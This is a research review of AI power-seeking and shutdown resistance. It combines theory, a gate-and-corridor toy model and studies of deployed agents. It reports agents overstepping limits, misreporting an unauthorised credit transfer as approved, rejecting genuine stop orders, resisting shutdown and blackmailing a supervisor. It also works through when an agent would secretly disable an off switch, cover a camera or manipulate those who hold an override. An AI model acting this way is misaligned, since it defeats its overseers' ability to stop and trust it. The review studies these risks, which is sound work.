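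Another way to avoid Dreamland is to put conditions on the agent's preferences instead of counting goals. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems of this kind. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop a shutdown button from being pressed, or try to get it pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. An agent that wants the button pressed is also a problem, because it might misbehave to get switched off. Anyone who wants to avoid this behavior has to build an agent that breaks at least one of the conditions.

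### When power-seeking is predictable

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how far the claim that agents seek power holds when nobody knows what an agent wants. The agent in his model faces a finite series of choices, values only the final outcome and maximises the expected value of that outcome. He defines it as having more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

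When one situation allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. For example, if a gate separates a corridor from a yard, an agent in the corridor can do everything with the gate open that it could do with the gate locked, and can also enter the yard. If the larger range of options extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can always make the outcomes it prefers a little more likely, it is certain to choose the larger range. It will even accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, since an agent that stays alive can usually get the same result as if it had been destroyed by doing nothing.

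Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that for such choices, no complete ranking by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

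| Agent's goal | Value of ruling one out | Value of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which position gives an agent more power depends on how easy the agent is to please. An agent that accepts every outcome but one wants protection against that outcome, while an agent that accepts only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it.

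This difficulty largely disappears for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore expects the argument to predict best if some future AI could plausibly overpower everyone else. He expects it to predict much less well for AIs in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals, and seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. An agent that already expects a very good outcome also has little to gain from seeking power. The argument thus predicts power-seeking best in the cases where it would be most dangerous, but it doesn't establish that such cases will arise.

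Having power in this sense need not take anything away from others. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so accommodating that any one of them could get any topping by asking for it, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power usually limits another's. In simulated mazes shared by two agents, the agents tended to compete over the states most useful to both, even when their final goals did not conflict.

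Gallow also studies an agent with random desires, and asks whether it has a better than one in n chance of choosing a particular act from a menu of n. He finds that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires and acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, gathering resources or improving its own intelligence. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

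The bias towards later choices comes closest to a general tendency to keep options open. It is weaker than it sounds, because a probability better than one in n can still be less than half. Gallow also distinguishes it from a bias towards power in the ordinary sense. An agent whose only goal is to deliver milk as quickly as possible would do worse if it stopped to collect resources on the way. Having more options can also make choosing take more effort and cause resentment among those with fewer. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, adds that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with. That would not protect people from an AI whose goals gave it no reason to deal with them.

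### A means can be dropped

An agent that seeks options as a means behaves differently from one whose objective is to have options, which affects how an operator can control it. On the small map, an agent whose best cell lies in the yard needs the gate open for its first four moves, until it has stepped through. After that, the operator can lock the gate without hindering the agent. An agent whose best cell lies in the pen or the corridor never needs the gate. With random goals, 7 goals in 24 don't require the gate, or 8 if one includes the goal of being switched off.

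An agent that maximises empowerment always has an incentive to keep the gate unlocked, because locking it lowers the agent's score even if the agent was never going to step through. The operator can't satisfy the agent first and restrict it afterwards, because the restriction itself reduces the agent's empowerment.

When an agent keeps options open only as a means to another goal, the operator can reduce the conflict with it by choosing the task well. Suppose the agent earns a single reward for delivering a parcel to a cell in the yard, and nothing before or after. After the delivery, it has no further use for an open gate and loses nothing by being switched off. If it instead earns a reward for every step it stays in that cell, it still doesn't need the gate once it is there, but it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would end the rewards. An agent that can't be sure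 the parcel arrived may also have a reason to stay on and check.

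## The argument that these systems are harder to control

The usual argument that an AI will resist control starts from a goal. In the standard example, from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a chess robot resists being turned off, copies itself onto other machines and gathers resources because these things help it win at chess. A system whose objective is to have options doesn't need a separate goal like winning at chess. If control takes options away, the system has a reason to avoid control whatever else it is doing.

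The argument starts with three premises:

1. Operators control a system mainly by removing options.
2. The system ranks situations by the options they leave it.
3. Some of these removals fall within its time horizon, and it can affect whether they happen.

It follows that the system has a reason to avoid control, and that this reason needs no further goal. Two more premises concern how long the conflict lasts and whether the operator can foresee it:

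4. The measure of options has no level at which it is satisfied, so no task is ever finished.
5. No target state tells the operator what the system will do.

This argument avoids the inference that agents will pursue survival because it is useful, which critics of the usual argument attack. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, and that some, such as respect for what people want, may count against staying on. A system whose only objective is to have options has no competing goals. But hardly anyone deploys a system like that, so this argument covers far fewer systems than the usual one.

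### The price of a gate and a switch

The small world of pen, corridor and yard gives a numerical example of the first three premises. Suppose the agent stands at the near end of the corridor, looks three steps ahead and scores each situation by its empowerment. With the gate open, it can reach 19 cells, for a score of 4.25 bits. With the gate locked, it can reach three, for a score of 1.58 bits. The off state scores 0. Locking the gate therefore lowers the agent's score by about 2.7 bits, and switching the agent off lowers it by the full 4.25.

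How far ahead the agent looks matters as much as the gate does. An agent that looks only two steps ahead can't reach the yard in that time, so locking the gate doesn't lower its score, although switching the agent off still lowers it by 1.58 bits. However, a short horizon only postpones the conflict until the agent is closer to the gate. On the last corridor cell, even an agent that looks one step ahead scores 4.09 bits with the gate open. If the gate locks, it can only stay where it is, so its score falls to 0, the same as in the off state.

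An operator might try to take the agent's options away in stages. Suppose the agent would lose 3 bits by resisting, perhaps because it would have to give up other options to do so. It would resist a sudden shutdown, which would lose it 4.25 bits. But it would accept the lock, which loses it 2.7, and then the switch, which by then loses it only 1.58. This approach fails if the agent expects the switch to follow the lock, because it then counts the whole loss at the start.

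A loss doesn't by itself lead an agent to resist control. Clark (2026) makes this point in *The Veto Variable* about agents with settled goals, for which the human power to override them is a constant threat. The threat gives such an agent an incentive to resist only if some available action would weaken the override and its benefits to the agent would outweigh its drawbacks. Where there is no such action, Clark says, the agent has only a "regret". Likewise, the first three premises give an option-seeker a reason to avoid control, but whether it acts on that reason depends on what it can do and what it would lose by doing it.

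### Controls that add options

The first premise is only partly true. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, divides proposed controls into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, through restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires. Motivational control tries to build a system that has no motivation to do harm. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, similarly distinguishes an AI's options from its motivations. Only capability control removes options, and operators can also use it to add them.

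Operators repair machines, supply them with power and give them wider access when they have behaved well. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith calls improving an AI's best option that doesn't involve going rogue "rewarding cooperation". An option-seeker should be unusually easy to reward this way. If the operator locks the gate but opens a door to 16 other cells at the same distance, the agent's score returns to 4.25 bits, because the score doesn't depend on which 16 cells it can reach. The exchange would not help a robot that has to deliver a parcel to the yard.

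However, rewards of this kind give the agent more to lose from being shut down. If the operator leaves the gate open and adds 16 cells as a reward, the agent can reach 35 cells, and it would lose 5.13 bits if switched off, instead of 4.25. The extra options may also help it resist shutdown. If empowerment improves an agent's chances of avoiding death, as Christov-Moore and colleagues hold, it should improve its chances of avoiding shutdown too.

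An operator also cannot compensate the system for a permanent shutdown, since a system that is off has no use for options. But if the operator switches the system off to repair it and then restarts it, the repair may benefit the system more than the pause harms it. The premise therefore holds best for the controls that operators need as a last resort.

### Requests and corrections

The second premise is true by definition for a pure option-seeker, but a designer might hope to build a system that makes exceptions when asked. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when Thorstad asks him to. The dog would otherwise prefer to eat it, but the request changes his preference. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked.

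Thornley's first theorem about shutdown assumes an agent that does not care whether anyone has tampered with the shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. If such an agent also meets the theorem's other conditions and prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad points out that some natural ways of making agents safe work by making them care about tampering, which the theorem assumes they do not.

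An option-seeker fits the assumption exactly. Its score depends on the number of cells it can reach from now on, regardless of whether the operator asked it to stay in the corridor or whether it jammed the lock to get out. A designer could add a term to the objective for respecting requests, but the system would then no longer be pursuing only options.

Another well-known remedy, making a machine uncertain about what people want, also works badly here. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell reports that such a machine has no incentive to stop people switching it off, and may have a reason to let them, because it can learn about its own objective from their decision. An option-seeker is certain of its objective, so it learns nothing about what it should pursue when people decide to switch it off.

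The operator may still know more than the system about which situations would leave it the most options. If the yard is about to flood, an operator who locks the gate saves the agent from losing options, and an agent that understood this would prefer the gate locked. Clark makes a similar exception for agents that expect human overrides to correct their mistakes. The exception doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because shutdown scores zero and no situation scores lower, so it can never save an option-seeker from anything worse.

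### Systems that do not model the operator

A system can benefit from the gate being open even if its model of the world doesn't include the possibility of someone locking it. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate, which can be wrong if its model is wrong. If the gate is always open in that model, the agent has no reason to interfere with the lock, because the lock doesn't affect its calculations. Many simple systems are probably harmless for this reason.

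The protection is unreliable, because a system can learn to avoid control without understanding it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites research indicating that a system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid or invite interruptions if they are frequent, and that only certain learning algorithms can be made "safely interruptible". For example, if the gate usually locks soon after a camera records the agent beside it, the agent can learn to cover the camera because this raises its score, without knowing that a person watches the recordings.

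A capable option-seeker also has some reason to learn more. Tarsney shows that, for an ideally rational agent, free information never reduces the range of outcomes it can bring about, and can widen it. Useful information of this kind is what makes gates lock. *The Law of Stop* adds that patience and the ability to distinguish between options, which make an agent useful, can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate a stop button. An operator who relies on the system's ignorance therefore relies on something developers are trying to remove.

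The other half of the third premise, that the system must be able to affect the removal, is more useful to operators. If the operator uses the off switch 10% of the time, for reasons the agent can't influence and with a mechanism it can't reach, the switch lowers the agent's score at the corridor entrance by 0.42 bits, but nothing the agent does would recover the loss.

### Can the score be satisfied?

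The fourth premise is that an option-seeker's reason to avoid constraints never ends. A delivery robot is finished once it has delivered its parcel, but an option-seeker with a horizon of three steps always has another three steps ahead, so its score gives it as much reason to avoid a locked gate tomorrow as today.

In a finite world, though, the score has a ceiling, which an agent reaches when it can get from every state to every other within its horizon. Long before that, further gains become very small because the score is logarithmic. An agent that can reach a million states has about 20 bits, and reaching another thousand would add only 0.0014 bits. It might seem that such a system would soon stop trying to expand.

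A pure option-seeker will act for even the smallest gain, because it has no effort or competing task to weigh against that gain. A person would not cross the street for a thousandth of a bit, because crossing takes effort. Reaching the ceiling does not make the system accept losses. That is when it has the most to lose from shutdown, which would take all 20 bits from the agent with a million states. The premise is therefore wrong about gains, which can run out, but right about losses.

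The logarithm makes an option-seeker cautious about large gambles, but not about small ones. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, make another choice. An agent with randomly chosen desires will often play, because most of its possible plans begin with playing. Gallow concludes that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival.

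An option-seeker in the yard, with 16 cells, would accept a 1 in 6 chance of permanent shutdown to have 28 cells instead. It would accept an even chance of shutdown only for more than 256. So if an operator threatens to switch the system off for breaking a rule, but would catch it only one time in six, the threat will not deter it from a breach that nearly doubles its options.

*The Law of Stop* reports a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of value can't make disobeying a shutdown command impermissible in every case, since the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. The slow growth of the agent's score helps somewhat here. Even a world with 10⁸⁰ states, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, offers at most 266 bits, so a penalty of 300 would exceed anything the agent could gain at one time. But the penalty only deters the agent to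 the extent that it expects to incur it. If it thinks the chance is 1%, the 300 bits count for only 3, fewer than it loses to the off switch at the corridor entrance. And where positions vary continuously, the score may have no upper limit.

### Predictable in outline

The fifth premise is the weakest when applied to systems whose objective is to have options. An operator who knows the measure, the horizon and the system's model of the world can often work out where the system will go. On the small map with the gate open, an agent that maximises empowerment over three steps will stop in the first corridor cell, while an agent pursuing an unknown goal might be heading for any of 24 cells.

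Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict agents with unknown goals. The proof concerns agents that use power for some other end, and different ends favour different kinds of power. An option-seeker's objective is itself a complete ranking, so the proof does not make it harder to predict. Even without exact calculations, an operator can expect such a system to move towards states that leave it more options, and can monitor access points, credentials and stores of general-purpose resources.

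Even when operators know where a system is heading, they may not know how it will get there. Salge and colleagues' block-building agent, for example, escaped the spreading lava by different means in different runs. An operator would like to know whether a system will deal with a locked gate by asking for the key, waiting or breaking the lock. If all three lead to the same yard within the horizon, they may score the same, and something trivial may decide which one the system chooses. There is also no finished product to inspect. Anyone can check whether a parcel has arrived, but a system that has more options than last week may have got them by permitted or forbidden means.

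The premise is much stronger for open-ended systems, because their later products are by definition harder to predict. A safety certificate for such a system expires for the same reason. But these systems don't fit the second premise, since they rank things by novelty and may readily give up options they have already explored. Systems that seek options as a means to a goal fit the second premise only as far as the goal requires, and the fourth premise can become false once the goal is achieved. No one kind of system fits all five premises well, so "harder to control" refers to different difficulties in different kinds of system.

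### A finished task

A goal-directed robot could be designed to earn 20 points for delivering a parcel to the yard, lose a point for every step it is running, and lose nothing once it is off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a design of this type from earlier research, in which every reward is negative except at the shutdown state, where it is zero. An agent that knows its environment and acts optimally will then go to the shutdown state. The parcel robot has a reason to deliver the parcel first, because the four-step trip leaves it 16 points ahead. After that, being switched off would prevent further losses.

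The designer has to set the point values correctly. If the parcel were worth only 3 points, the robot would go straight through the door to the off state and leave the parcel behind. It might also misbehave after the delivery if that were the quickest way to get someone to press the switch. Still, the design lets the operator get the parcel delivered and then shut the robot down.

A designer could try the same trick on an option-seeker by subtracting 5 bits per step from its score everywhere except in the off state. No place on the map scores as much as 5 bits at a horizon of three steps, so every place now has a negative score, and the agent goes straight to the off state. It has no parcel to deliver first, so the designer has a system that either avoids shutdown or shuts down before doing anything useful. To get useful work out of it, the designer would also have to give it a task.

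### A future that runs through people

An AI that tries to maximise its options might need people to do so, which would seem to give it a good reason to treat them well. *Optionality preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such an AI would preserve human agency, because people are one of the main sources of new possibilities on Earth and coercion reduces what they produce.

Suppose people keep building onto the yard until an agent that works with them can reach 256 cells, worth 8 bits. Without them, it could reach only the original 16, worth 4 bits. The people also have an off switch, which they use 10% of the time for reasons the agent can't influence, so cooperation is worth 7.2 bits on average. Because this is far more than the 4 bits it would have alone, the agent has a strong reason to keep the people free and building.

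But the agent would do better still if it could secretly disable the switch and keep the builders, which would give it the full 8 bits. If the builders would leave on finding out, returning the agent to 4 bits, it does better by disabling the switch whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. If they would also manage to switch it off, the threshold falls to 10%. In this example, people's ability to detect tampering and respond to it protects the operator, and the agent's need for the builders matters only because they might leave.

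An agent can also make the switch less effective without tampering with it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) shows that even an agent that always obeys a shutdown instruction can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If stopping it would do enough damage, a careful overseer has no reason to give the instruction. In the example, an agent that made itself so useful that people pressed the switch only 1% of the time would have 7.92 bits, nearly as many as if it had broken the switch.

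Clark finds the same gap in systems that really do value human welfare. Such a system would not destroy people, but it might manipulate those who hold the override. Suppose a thousand people benefit from the system and three of them can stop it. If everyone's welfare counts equally and simply adds up, manipulating those three puts at most 0.3% of the total at risk. The override would still exist, but nobody would use it. A system could therefore cooperate with humanity in general while putting up considerable resistance to the particular people in charge. The forum post's argument has a further limit, suggested by its description of people as "currently" generative: the reason for preserving their agency would weaken if machines became a richer source of new possibilities.

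### A rich simulated world

An operator might offer an option-seeker a very large simulated space instead of confining it to a small one. Suppose the simulation has a million reachable states, and the agent's score counts them just as it counts cells in the yard. The simulation is worth 20 bits and the yard 4, so the agent enters the simulation. Wissner-Gross's suggestion to io9 that such AIs may be antithetical to boxes seems not to apply to a box with more reachable states inside than outside. A system that favours path entropy would need only a supply of random noise to keep its score high.

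The idea resembles Thorstad's Dreamland, but it applies better to an option-seeker. An agent with ordinary goals might decide that a million ways of counting sheep are much the same, while an option-seeker would treat them as a million options if its measure counts them separately.

If the agent could still reach the yard from inside, the extra 16 cells would add only about 0.00002 bits. The power supply outside would matter much more. The agent loses 2 bits from a 10% chance that the operator will turn off the computer, so if anything it does in the simulation can affect the outside world, it has a reason to protect the machine it runs on. By solving confinement, the operator has made the agent's loss from the off switch nearly five times as large as it was at the corridor entrance.

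If nothing the agent does can affect the outside world, the third premise is false and the arrangement is safe, but the operator gets no use out of it. Once the simulation contains useful problems and people act on the agent's answers, the agent can affect the outside world through them. The operator has to choose how much of this influence to allow, as with any other confined system.

### The five levers compared

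Some of these difficulties arise with any AI that has the wrong objective and can plan. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts such a system with a crashed plane or a melted-down reactor. A planning system with a conflicting objective may work against the people trying to fix the problem, whereas the damage from a reactor, though hard to clean up, does not. A difficulty is specific to systems that seek fewer constraints if it comes from the pursuit of options or novelty itself.

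Option-seekers may be easier to control through retraining than other systems. Retraining changes an agent's choices but not its options, so an agent that always moves to the next state with the most empowerment loses nothing by it. An agent that adds up its empowerment over time could lose some, because after retraining it might walk into a pen and stay there, which would lower the total. Goal-directed agents have a more general reason to resist retraining if, as Gallow argues, they are biased towards keeping their present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that they have this bias.

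| Lever | Options as the objective | Open-ended search | Options as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Distinct: the off state has the lowest possible score, whether or not any work remains | Shared while there is more to find; no conflict once the novelty runs out | Shared: depends on whether the goal is finished, and a designer can make shutdown the best ending |
| Confining | Distinct: closing an exit costs the system even if it would never use it, but a richer space inside can make up for this | Distinct: the operator can't list in advance what to keep out of reach | Shared: a conflict only if the goal needs something outside |
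| Withholding permissions | Distinct: unused permissions still count, although others can replace them | Distinct: nobody knows which permissions the next product will need or misuse | Shared: the system needs only what helps with the goal |
| Capping resources | Distinct: no amount is enough until the world runs out, though each doubling of options adds only one bit | Shared with any large search: a cap slows it down | Shared: a modest budget may be enough, unless the system wants to be ever more certain of success |
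| Retraining | Often easier: no loss for a system that ranks only its next state, but a loss for one that adds up its score over time | Distinct: there may be no goal to defend, but later search can undo the training | Shared: the system may protect its goal, though philosophers dispute how general this is |

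## What current AI agents do when limits stand in their way

Most AI agents that companies deploy today are language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers train them to follow instructions and finish tasks. They don't reward them for having options, unlike the researchers who trained the empowerment agent in the survival game Crafter. Studies of deployed agents therefore test only the instrumental route, in which a system breaks a limit because doing so helps with its task. In tests published in 2026, agents rarely did this, and mostly when the permitted way of doing the task was blocked.

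### Shortcuts around a blocked route

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computing tasks of the kind a remote office worker might do. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the agent had to find. In one task, a team's cloud budget is running out. The agent can scale services down and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the approval that finance requires. In three other tasks, the shortcut involves interfering with maintenance, cost or shutdown controls.

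Every model did all eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the computer after each run, so the score did not depend on the agent's own report. The researchers settled two cases by hand. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open (the baseline) | 4 |
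| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes plus an existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The overall rate combines very different situations, and in 18 of the 86 cases the agent had permission. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs (2%). Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, while raising the stakes made no difference.

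When agents could not finish a task without breaking a rule, most left it unfinished. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still short of credits and stopped. GLM-5.1 instead transferred 500 credits from another team and said that finance would sort it out later.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also read through the 86 cases. In 83 of them, the agent was clearly trying to complete its task. It had tried the official route first in 74 of those, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the limit before crossing it. Ignorance of the rules therefore explains few of the cases, although an agent can open a document without understanding it. Some final reports were false, including one that described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. The researchers found no evidence of coherent planning against users.

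The most useful comparison for option-seeking is between the two versions that permitted the shortcut. Agents took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. An agent that valued spare credits or a longer-running machine for their own sake should have taken them in both versions, but these agents nearly always left them alone when they were no use for the task. The numbers are small, though, and an agent may not notice a shortcut that doesn't help it.

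The behaviour also varied widely between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a follow-up on the three worst tasks, the Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did stating the limit in the prompt. Giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck worked equally well, even though it added a permitted option and took nothing away.

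### Ten jobs in a row as a system administrator

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. Each model ran ten sessions under each of four conditions, working through ten maintenance jobs per continuous session, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. The study counted an action as power-seeking if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the job required. For example, an agent asked to create a restricted account for an auditor might also give itself unrestricted access.

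Another language model judged the logs and flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these flags, leaving 40 cases. After a statistical correction for the judging model's errors, the models' rates ranged from 0% to 5.56%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, though part of it was probably due to confusion. The model could see the names of the jobs still in the queue, and it sometimes started the next one before anyone had assigned it, guessing from the name what to do. It overstepped in those cases, but this doesn't look like an attempt to gain more control.

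It is harder to know how many cases the judge missed. As a positive control, Azarm and colleagues openly instructed a model to gain privileges and to persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, which shows that it detects blatant cases. For subtler ones, people checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had cleared. They agreed with every verdict in the sample and assumed that the rest were right too. If the judge had missed one case in every hundred cleared tasks, there would be about 27 more cases. The researchers had also tuned the judge to ignore unneeded use of administrator rights where this was common practice, so the published rates are probably too low.

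In two of the four conditions, the prompt included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The threat alone did not increase power-seeking, which the judge flagged in 1% of tasks with the threat and 2% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to repair jobs it had failed earlier, and wrote openly that it was doing so to stay above 70%. Most employers would welcome this reaction from an employee, but it shows that a warning about termination changes what the agent works on.

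Difficulty mattered more than threats. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took an agent 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of those that took five or fewer. This fits the finding about blocked routes, since agents tend to overstep after the ordinary approach has failed. Gemini's confusion may account for some of the link, however. The judge flagged none of Grok 4 Fast's tasks, partly because it gave up early, completing at most 43% of its tasks in any condition.

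The most worrying result for an operator comes from sessions in which Azarm and colleagues sent the agent a security alert, with the correct verification code, ordering it to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The researchers scored this as resistance to goal modification, separately from the results in the 0 to 5.56% range.

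The agents usually said they kept working because they doubted the alert was genuine. It arrived as an ordinary user message, and Claude Opus 4.6 argued that an attacker could have copied the code from its original instructions. Some suspicion is sensible, since an agent that obeyed every emergency message would be easy to sabotage. But the order to stop was genuine, and the agent kept working. Its behavior in the transcripts can be explained without assuming it preferred to stay on, but an operator who needs the system to stop has the same problem either way.

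### The shutdown experiments and the reply

The best-known evidence that language models resist being switched off comes from a 2025 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. As Thorstad describes it, they asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

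Nobody had told these models to put shutdown ahead of finishing the problems, so the result may show little more than persistence with an assigned task. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut the resistance rate to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

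A team at Google DeepMind then tested whether the remaining resistance came from ambiguous instructions. The models may not have known which instruction took priority, or that they were supposed to keep requesting problems and so trigger the shutdown. According to Thorstad, clarifying both points eliminated resistance in the three models the team tested. Resistance stayed at zero when the instructions added that a newer system would replace the model, although a strong drive to survive should have produced resistance in that case. The models also complied every time when the order to shut down came after they had submitted their answers.

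This reply is a convincing argument against the idea that these models value survival for its own sake, but a much weaker one against the instrumental explanation, which predicts the same results. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths should stop avoiding it once the maths is done, or once it learns that finishing matters less than complying. Clear instructions worked because the models gave them more weight than the task. An operator can rely on such instructions only for conflicts that somebody mentioned in advance, and the experiments show that even wording that seems clear can leave a gap.

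Thorstad adds that the experiment involved no serious harm, and that the persistent trouble came mostly from one model out of thirteen. Both are good reasons not to treat the study as a forecast of catastrophe. *Instrumental Choices* indicates that the experiment's high rates also don't carry over to other settings. Its agents took forbidden shortcuts at a rate of 2% when the official route was open. Its tasks gave the agent a documented procedure to follow, while the maths experiment left the agent to work out which of two instructions mattered more.

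In another 2025 experiment, set in a fictional company, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This result is harder to interpret because such a theatrical scenario may lead a model to play the part that the story seems to call for. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept their own tasks mundane partly for this reason.

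### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding. If staying switched on and gathering resources help it succeed, this stage might teach it to do both. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training.

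Each copy answered the same 76 written scenarios. Another language model scored whether each answer contained worrying reasoning, for example about evading shutdown, running copies of itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
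| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose before reinforcement learning began, and by the end it was less than half its starting level. The peak at step 200 may be partly noise, because a single scenario changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points and the neighbouring checkpoints had rates of 34.2% and 38.2%. The later decline is steadier. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, although nobody measured the stages in between.

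One plausible explanation is that this method rewards the model only when an automatic check confirms its answer, for example to a maths or coding problem. Having more resources or staying in operation longer would not have helped it much with that. The study doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning on jobs that last for days, with budgets to spend and machines to keep running, would have a different effect.

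The exact figures may also be unreliable. The scenarios collected written answers, not actions, and some practically invited scheming, including one that asked the model to include steps that people might not notice. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak, little better than chance. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words. If later versions of the model spent longer thinking, more of their answers might have ended before reaching anything worrying. The researchers warn against using the result as evidence that models trained this way are safe.

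### The inbox incident

In February 2026, an agent broke a clear limit in a way that none of these tests would have caught. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email and calendars. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting them anyway. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports that the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

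Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The agent had worked well when she first tried it on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was far bigger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long job exceeds that limit, the software around the model replaces the earlier text with a summary, a process called compaction. By Yue's account, the summary lost her instruction to wait. The agent still had the job of clearing up the inbox, so it went ahead. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find.

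The lost instruction explains why the deletions started, but not why they continued after Yue objected. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* includes a possible explanation from other users, who pointed out that a plain "stop" message has a hard-coded effect in OpenClaw. Yue had used different words to order it to stop, and didn't know how to trigger the hard-coded stop from where she was.

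These accounts contain no evidence that the agent sought more freedom. Deleting email gave it no new access, and a system that valued keeping its options open would have had more reason to keep the messages, since some deletions can't be undone. The operator still lost control for a while. An agent can break a limit without any incentive to escape it if the limit drops out of its instructions.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-created the incident with a different model and a simulated inbox. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and 28 of those ended in deletions, compared with two of the 25 sessions in which the summary included it.

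Repeating the instruction after compaction only reduced the violations to 13. The summary can also change the task. In one session, it turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional email and spam, which conflicted with the reminder to wait. Wang and colleagues had more success when they stored such instructions separately and attached them to every summary. In their wider tests, this preserved over 90% of the instructions, while ordinary summaries preserved 17% on average.

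In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. On a test with three rules against cheating, the first summary lost one rule on average, and about two were gone after ten summaries. An agent on a long job can therefore come to treat more and more actions as allowed, which from the outside would look as if the agent were removing its own constraints.

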